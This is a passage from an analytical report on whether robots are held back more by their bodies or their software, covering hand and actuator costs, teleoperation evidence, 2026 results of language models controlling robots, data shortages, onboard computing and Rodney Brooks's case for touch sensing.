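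- **Roller screws.** These turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, much as a muscle pulls, and can carry heavy loads in a leg. Threaded rollers run between a shaft and a nut, and grinding the threads accurately takes slow, specialised machines. Good ones have typically cost hundreds of dollars each or more.
- **Motors.** The copper and steel are cheap. A joint motor may contain 50 grams of strong neodymium magnets, worth only a few dollars, but China makes about 90% of the world's supply and has required export licences for some types since April 2025. Magnets are therefore a bigger risk to production than to the price.

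The retail prices of complete robots show roughly how cheap the parts have become. 1X offered NEO for $20,000 in late 2025. iFixit lists 75 degrees of freedom for the robot, 44 of them in the hands, so it costs $267 per degree of freedom, including the battery, computer, assembly and any profit. Unitree, a Chinese company, began selling its small R1 humanoid in 2025 for $5,900. The R1 has 26 joints and no dexterous hands, so it costs $227 per joint. Both companies may be selling at a loss to win customers, so these prices are only a rough guide to costs.

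Nvidia's developer kit for the robot version of Thor cost $3,499 at its launch in August 2025. An R1 therefore cost less than twice as much as a leading robot computer. For hands, the comparison with the computer depends entirely on which hand a buyer chooses:

| Hand | Powered degrees of freedom | Price of one hand |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (open design, tendons) | 15 | about $600 |
| RUKA (open design, tendons) | 6 | under $1,300 |
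| Linkerbot O6 | 6 | about $1,500 |
| LEAP Hand V2 (open design) | 8 | about $2,000 |
| Sharpa Wave (motors in the joints) | 22 | over $50,000 |

These figures come from *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*. A pair of Sharpa hands costs almost 30 times as much as the Thor kit, while a pair of CRAFT hands costs about a third as much as the kit. The cheaper CRAFT hand can still pick up a raspberry without crushing it, and its soft plastic joints bend on impact where a metal joint might break. In *Designing and Teaching Dexterous Robot Hands*, Shaw (2026) likewise describes putting motors in the joints of the first LEAP hand for simplicity, then mixing rigid and soft parts in the second for strength and durability. But the price of an open design mostly covers parts that the buyer has to print and assemble, and includes no guarantee that the hand will survive a year of work.

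By late 2026, walking bodies, cameras and simple hands had become cheap, but no hand on sale combined human dexterity with several years of proven use. The best hands cost far more than the computers that control them, which supports part of premise 4. The support would be stronger if the high price came from expensive materials, but a hand contains very little material. The price mostly reflects small production runs, precise assembly and development, and these costs per hand tend to fall as volume rises. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* forecasts good hands for a few thousand dollars within five years.

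### Why hardware improves more slowly than software

Tesla can send better driving software to its cars over the internet, but when Hardware 3 proved inadequate, the cars needed new parts. This problem is worse for robots, because so many of their parts move and wear out.

Testing is also slow. A hand that should last ten years at 5,760 grasps a day, 250 days a year, has to survive 14.4 million grasps. At one grasp per second, day and night, the test takes more than five months. Testing a hundred hands at once shows how often they fail early, but it doesn't make any of them wear out faster. Engineers can speed up wear by raising the load or the temperature, at the risk of causing failures that would never happen in normal use. If a tendon snaps in the fourth month, they may have to change the design, wait weeks for new parts and start again, whereas a programmer can often test a correction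 the same day.

Physical limits also slow the improvement of motors and batteries. No new design will get a hundred times the torque from a motor of the same size, because copper overheats and the strongest magnets have improved only modestly since the 1980s. Better software, by contrast, sometimes does the same job with a hundredth of the computing, as happened repeatedly in chess. Batteries store a few per cent more energy per kilogram each year. At 5% a year, doubling takes about 14 years, far longer than language models of a given ability have taken to halve in size.

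Hardware can still improve quickly when another industry has paid for the development. Drones brought down the price of small, powerful motors, as electric cars did for batteries and phones did for cameras. Legged robots benefited from all three. No other product needs millions of tiny, shock-resistant finger joints with touch-sensitive skin, so robot makers have had to develop those themselves. If they begin to sell hundreds of thousands of hands, prices could fall fast, but it will still take years to prove that the hands last for ten years.

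## Whether robots are held back by their bodies or by their software

When a robot drops a plate, the cause could be a poor hand or poor software. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, helps to show which. If the person can use the robot to do a job that its own software can't, the body is good enough for that job and the limit is the software.

One commenter in *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* uses this test to argue that software is the limit. Remote-controlled robots can already fold sheets, move boxes and get around a cluttered room. If a cheap program could control them as well as a person with the same practice and sensors, the commenter expects that making robots would immediately become very profitable and that billions would exist within a few years. Others reply that affordable robots are slow and fragile, and that people are cheaper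 for many jobs.

Even with perfect software, the forecast would depend on how long the robot's hardware lasts. As a rough calculation, suppose the program lets a $20,000 robot work at a fifth of human speed for 20 hours a day. Each day it does what a person does in four hours, or 1,460 hours of human work a year. If the robot lasts three years, it costs less than $5 for each of those hours. If it wears out after one year, it costs nearly $14, before repairs.

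### People at the controls

In 2025, people and language models steered the same small delivery robot through a set of household errands, using the same commands. The people completed 95% of the tasks on average and the best model completed 40%, so the robot's body was not what held the models back.

The evidence from humanoids is more mixed. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried 1X's home robot NEO in October 2025, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The body could do both jobs, but so slowly that few households would pay an operator to do them.

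Surgical robots show what a robot can do with a good body. Surgeons performed about 2.7 million operations in 2024 with the da Vinci, whose instruments they steer from a console near the patient. For more than two decades, until that year, the instruments gave them no sense of force, so they stitched tissue by watching how it stretched. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University put learned software in control of the same type of arms. The software clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders from dead pigs. It succeeded every time, though it worked more slowly than a surgeon. But a da Vinci costs around $2 million, and hospitals have to replace many of its instruments after 10 to 18 operations.

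When someone uses an artificial hand, a human brain controls a hand much simpler than a natural one. At the first Cybathlon, a 2016 contest in Zurich for people with disabilities, Robert Radocy won the artificial-arm race against rivals with motorised hands. He worked his gripper with a cable from his shoulder, which let him feel how hard he was pulling. Skill and a little feedback made up for the gripper's lack of fingers, although he also had a healthy hand to help. Users of artificial hands are still much slower than people with natural hands. In a standard test, healthy adults can move roughly 75 small blocks over a barrier in a minute, while users of artificial hands typically move 15 to 30.

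On at least one task, software has matched human operators. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops software for many kinds of robot, released a model that can combine skills it learned separately (*π0.7*, 2026). The model folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. The Decoder reports that it succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as experienced operators on their first attempts with the same arms. The operators would probably have improved with practice, so 80% may not be the most those arms can do.

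### What an operator can't show

If the operator succeeds, the robot's body is good enough, but failure is much weaker evidence about the body because the fault may lie in the connection between person and robot. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* quotes a list of such faults by Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with him. Operators usually can't feel forces at the robot's wrists. They have no sense of touch, and they have trouble doing more with the robot's fingers than opening and closing them. Holson guesses from videos that robots working this way are accurate to about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for folding towels but not for threading a needle.

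These faults also affect software that learns from recordings of operators. If no operator can control a robot's individual fingers well, the recordings contain no examples of good finger control, and the software may not learn to make full use of an excellent hand. Training by trial and error can produce skills that the operators never showed.

A better connection between the operator and the robot can help too. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's, the wearer feels resistance at the joints, and sensors on the robot hand record each touch. If people could do much more with this device than when controlling the same robot hand through a headset, part of what looked like a hardware limit would be a limit of the controls.

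An operator may also succeed only because software is doing the hardest part. Someone steering a walking humanoid tells it where to go, while a program keeps it upright by sending corrections to a dozen leg joints hundreds of times a second, which no person could do.

### Epoch AI's survey

For Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed how well robots could do 14 tasks without human control. For each task they took the best robot of any shape and looked at its reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data. They then put each task in one of five grades:

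| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production deployment | picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | taking a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Validated in the lab | sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
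| Early research | assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots that mainly move around did best. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Moving around also doesn't require managing contact forces, so movement skills learned in a simulator work more reliably in the real world.

Warehouse picking is the main exception among handling tasks. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability there was above 99% and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles both books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. The warehouse has been arranged to suit the robot, which isn't possible in a family kitchen.

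Robots had barely begun to assemble furniture. The best one Rivière and Denain found could position one type of wooden plank, while a person put in all the screws. On a set of harder tasks, such as turning a key in a lock, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. The company had collected less than nine hours of data for most of these tasks.

Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't regard this as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But compared with a person's eight-hour shift, the longer day makes up for only a 2.5-fold difference in speed. A robot ten times slower would do a quarter of a shift's work in a day. Slowness matters less in a home, where the owner can leave the robot folding laundry and go out.

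The survey identifies transfer, or carrying skills over to new tasks and places, as the main bottleneck. In most demonstrations, engineers had trained the robot for one task in one place, and few companies showed what happened when either changed. This points to software, since moving a robot to another kitchen doesn't wear out or weaken its hands. But the survey had to rely heavily on companies' own videos, which rarely show broken hardware, so it is much weaker evidence about how long robots last than about what they can do once.

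Results also depend heavily on which tasks a test includes. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put robots' success rate on household tasks at about 12%.

### Results from the second half of 2026

The survey came out before general-purpose language models became good at controlling robots. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a robot arm costing about $150 to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with no special training for that arm. It used camera images to choose where the gripper should go, and a simple program calculated the joint angles. According to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

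Later results complement the teleoperation test by keeping the body the same and changing only the software. XDOF, a company that supplies robot equipment, tests models on 16 tasks with two-armed robots and repeats each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time in September and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra 41.2% in November. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which shows that the robots' bodies were already good enough for these tasks. Other models had failed in all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt.

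*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a similar comparison by the data company Toloka. When a two-armed robot had to select the right object, conventional control software succeeded 30% of the time and Astra 90%, at about $5 per attempt.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index. For two years, the leading system's odds of outscoring π0, a Physical Intelligence model from 2024, doubled about every five months. Since September, those odds have doubled about every five weeks, and language models now hold the top two places. But in one test with real robots, the best model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing.

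If those figures include the failed attempts, a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs $11.50. That would explain why Playground expects a completed task to take three minutes and cost $12 within a year, "purely by failing less", if the recent pace continues and the model finishes nine in ten tasks. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish only about a quarter of them. Three months is too short to choose between those forecasts with any confidence, and Playground has some interest in the subject looking exciting because it sells robot evaluations.

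Language models are still much better at understanding a task than at handling things. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated contest in which four language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and judging space, but trailed the best specialised model at jobs like opening doors and pouring. One language model recognised a pot but gripped it badly. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, so the hands had not caused the failure.

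Another simulated test didn't include a human operator, which makes its failures harder to explain. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes language models steering a Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands. After five practice runs per task, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 new attempts and made no mistakes on a toy piano or an abacus. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no laundry reached the washing machine. Nothing wears out in a simulator, so durability can't explain these failures. The software or the design of the simulated hands could, and the quickest way to find out which would be to have a person control the simulated robot.

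Specialised systems have improved as well. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's humanoid reached a 98% success rate on some factory tasks after four months of adjustments. That is impressive for a humanoid, but a 2% failure rate would still mean 20 interruptions a day for a robot performing 1,000 daily operations.

### Training compute and the shortage of data

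If software is the problem, companies might solve it with bigger training runs. Epoch AI found that the largest models for handling objects were typically trained with about 1% of the computing used for the leading models in other fields. In its data, which end in mid-2025, training took 6.1e22 FLOP for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and 5e26 for xAI's Grok 4, about 8,000 times as much. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of computing doesn't seem to be what holds robots back, since companies could afford far more of it.

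Even the 1% overstates how much computing has gone into learning to handle objects. Google's PaLM-SayCan robot system is listed in the data at 2.5e24 FLOP, the same as PaLM, the language model inside it, and nearly all of its training was on text.

Epoch AI's trend line for the leading robot models rises about 4.5-fold a year, but the comparison with general models is already partly out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the leading general models, is now also the best robot controller on Playground's index. Astra controls robots far better than one would expect from its programming skill, so Playground thinks AI companies have begun training general models specifically for robots. If so, they may have found a way to make general training useful for movement, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how much robot data this took.

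The most likely reason the training runs are small is a lack of data. In late 2025, the company Generalist AI announced one of the largest known collections of robot recordings, which contained 270,000 hours. Llama 3.1's training text would take about 1.3 billion hours to read aloud, almost 5,000 times as long. The comparison is inexact because an hour of robot video contains more raw data than an hour of speech, but robot recordings are also much more repetitive.

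More robots would produce more data. HumanoidMegaHub puts humanoid shipments in the first nine months of 2026 at more than 38,000. If each of those robots recorded 2,000 hours of useful work a year, they would need 17 years to reach 1.3 billion hours, and many of them work in theme parks and shops, where they handle very little. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) points out that companies developing self-driving cars had millions of drivers to learn from, because people bought cars long before cars could drive themselves, while hardly anyone buys a robot arm before it can do something useful.

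Researchers have three main ways to get more data, and each leaves out something important.

**Teleoperated recordings** contain the robot's own camera pictures and joint movements, so software can copy them directly. An operator typically repeats a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says that each step towards handling new tables, lighting or socks seems to take about ten times more data. Three such steps would turn nine hours of recordings into 9,000 hours, which would take one operator more than four years of full-time work.

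**Human video** is far more plentiful. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do everyday jobs, and Figure is collecting first-person video. Software can estimate where the hands are in each frame and convert those positions into robot movements. But a picture of a hand holding an egg doesn't show how hard the hand is squeezing, and the robot's fingers differ from the person's in length, strength and friction.

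**Simulation** can provide any amount of practice. The program calculates how the robot and nearby objects move in each small fraction of a second, and rewards attempts that succeed. Researchers randomly vary the friction, weights and motor strengths so that the software learns movements robust enough for the real world. OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube this way in 2019, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice, but the real hand succeeded on the hardest scrambles only about 20% of the time. Simulators are good enough for walking, where a foot mostly meets firm ground, but they are much less accurate for handling a wet sponge or a crumpled shirt.

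General models may reduce the need for all three. Their training already covers what a teapot is for, and some can use that knowledge to write a working program. In the test reported in EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026), Claude wrote programs beforehand for eight tasks on a real two-armed robot and took no part in the trials. For tasks that such programs can handle, a robot may not need thousands of hours of recordings.

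### The computers that run robots

Control models vary greatly in size and speed. The figures for RT-2, Google's pioneering robot model, come from *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026).

| Model | Parameters | Speed | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, largest version (2023) | 55 billion | 1 to 3 commands per second | four chips outside the robot |
| π0 (2024) | about 3 billion | about 14 plans per second, each with up to 50 movements | one RTX 4090 |
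| Helix (2025), planning part | 7 billion | 7 to 9 updates per second | on the robot |
| Helix (2025), movement part | 80 million | 200 commands per second | on the robot |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | not published | pauses of seconds between moves | data centre |

Figure's Helix has two parts because understanding a room and moving a finger need different speeds. The large, slower part processes the scene and selects an action, while the small, faster part adjusts the joints. The large part can keep up with a cup that stays in place, but it is too slow to respond when the cup slips.

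We can estimate how much computing a model like π0 needs. It divides the pictures from three cameras into about 800 pieces and uses about 3 billion parameters on each. Making ten plans a second therefore takes

800 pieces × 3e9 parameters × 2 FLOP × 10 plans per second = 4.8e13 FLOP/s.

This is about a tenth of the speed of Tesla's AI4 car computer and a twentieth of the speed of Nvidia's Thor. At two bytes per parameter, reading the model from memory ten times a second takes 60 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, and Thor has 273. A robot running a model of this size needs no more computing power than a car does.

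Larger models come close to the limit. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon is using a robot model with 62 billion parameters on 500 robots. If the model uses all its parameters each time it runs and each takes up one byte, a Thor chip could read it from memory only about four times a second. Processing the same 800 pieces at that rate would take 4e14 FLOP/s, less than half of what the chip can do, so memory bandwidth would run out before arithmetic did, as with language models.

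A general language model would not need much more speed than a car's computer has, but it would probably need much more memory. One attempt at Playground's hardest tasks costs $11.50. At GPT-6 Astra's price of about $50 per million tokens, that buys 230,000 tokens, or about 1,300 a second for three minutes. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, this rate takes 2.6e14 FLOP/s, about half of AI4's speed. The real figure could be several times higher, because tokens for reading pictures cost less than tokens for writing text, so the same money pays for more of them. Williams says Astra is far too big to run on board a robot.

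It also isn't fast enough. When someone had Astra control a four-legged robot's walk directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for only 5 seconds, according to 机器之心. One solution is to have the large model supervise a small, fast one. Anthropic found that its models handled objects far better this way than by controlling the robot directly. The strongest supervisors helped the small model with tasks it couldn't do alone, but it did slightly better unsupervised on tasks it already knew.

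Whether robots need more computing than cars therefore depends on how varied their tasks are. A robot that folds towels all day needs less computing than a car, and it can pause while it computes, which a car on a motorway can't. A household robot that has to do whatever its owner asks may need a language model's breadth as well as fast reactions. Tesla's decision to give its AI5 chip to Optimus before its cars fits this view, though the company also has commercial reasons.

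### Brooks and the case for touch

Brooks makes the best-known argument that more data alone won't be enough. It builds on his point that nobody can yet record and replay touch, whereas engineers had already prepared the data for machines that learned from speech, pictures and text. Speech software, for example, cuts the signal into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and measures the strength of different pitches. Image networks are built to recognise a cat anywhere in a picture, and language models receive text already divided into tokens. Companies that train robots on video alone don't record touch.

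He also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most systems learn to choose each movement based on current sensor readings, but people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Someone looking for keys in a bag expects to feel cloth, then metal, and moves their fingers differently once they feel the metal.

Brooks predicted in September 2025 that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had said six months earlier that useful humanoids were "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

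The part about prepared data is weaker than it used to be. Many recent vision models cut a picture into patches and learn most of the rest, so a large amount of data can replace some of the engineering. Language models are also a difficult case for Brooks. Researchers had long expected that a machine couldn't use words properly without experience of the things they refer to, and he admits that language models do. One of his readers asked whether enough video might similarly make up for missing touch.

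Physical Intelligence soon tested that idea. In September 2025, Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoids, which Brooks cited as examples of what robots couldn't do. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, the company's robots had completed 11 of the 15, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. The robots had simple grippers, cameras near their fingers and no force sensors. Holson had thought some of the tasks would require force sensing, but the robots could apparently judge force from how the bread and their rubber fingertips bent, much as surgeons judge it from stretched tissue.

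This is strong evidence against the claim that robots can't learn such tasks from cameras. It doesn't show that robots can do the tasks dependably, because their average success rate was only about half. It also doesn't cover tasks that need information the cameras never receive. Brooks's argument is strongest there, because training can't recover that information. When another reader told him about a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job, Brooks replied that she still can't reach into a bag and recognise objects she can't see, as factory workers constantly have to do. Yang and colleagues' robot found a marker in an opaque bag far more often with touch than without, which supports his point.

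### More data on present hardware

Those who expect learning to solve the problem can argue that most valuable jobs don't need much touch. Folding, sorting, tidying and loading shelves mostly happen in view of a camera, and XDOF's results show how quickly better software can improve what the same arms do. Dream Labs says its model can control two-armed robots it has never encountered, and notes that capable pairs of arms now cost as little as $2,000. Even if software improves at only a fraction of its recent rate, cheap arms with simple grippers could become useful long before anyone perfects an artificial fingertip.

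Forecasts based on this view have often been wrong about timing. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, recall that a Wall Street analyst said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, but they think the evidence is stronger this time. Holson has cut his own estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, but he warns that a product can come long after a working demonstration. Waymo was testing cars on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

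Robots are also getting better at precise contact, though from a low level. Playground reports no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds in three months. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude programmed a robot dog about 20 times faster than the fastest human team but still couldn't handle a ball precisely.

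### Different limits for different tasks

A more moderate view is that bodies and software both hold robots back, and that how much each matters depends on the task. Software is the main limit when a human operating the same robot does clearly better than its software, as with household errands. Touch is the limit when the robot has to work where it can't see. When operators can do a job only very slowly, as with NEO and the dishwasher, the hands, the controls and the missing feedback probably all contribute.

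Some limits would remain even if the software were perfect. Brooks warns people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking humanoid. Doubling every dimension of a robot increases its mass eightfold, and so also its energy at a given speed. A large humanoid can therefore be dangerous when it falls, even if a small one seems harmless. Better software can make falls rarer, but a two-legged robot that loses power will still fall. Holson prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base for this reason, and Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels too.

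Bodies and software can also make up for each other's weaknesses. One commenter in the hardware-or-software discussion points out that perfect software could do a great deal with cheap arms, and that engineers need better sensors, special grippers and carefully arranged workplaces partly because the software is poor. Vulcan works well because Amazon could arrange a warehouse around it. A robot in a home with toys left on the stairs needs better software, a tougher body, or both.
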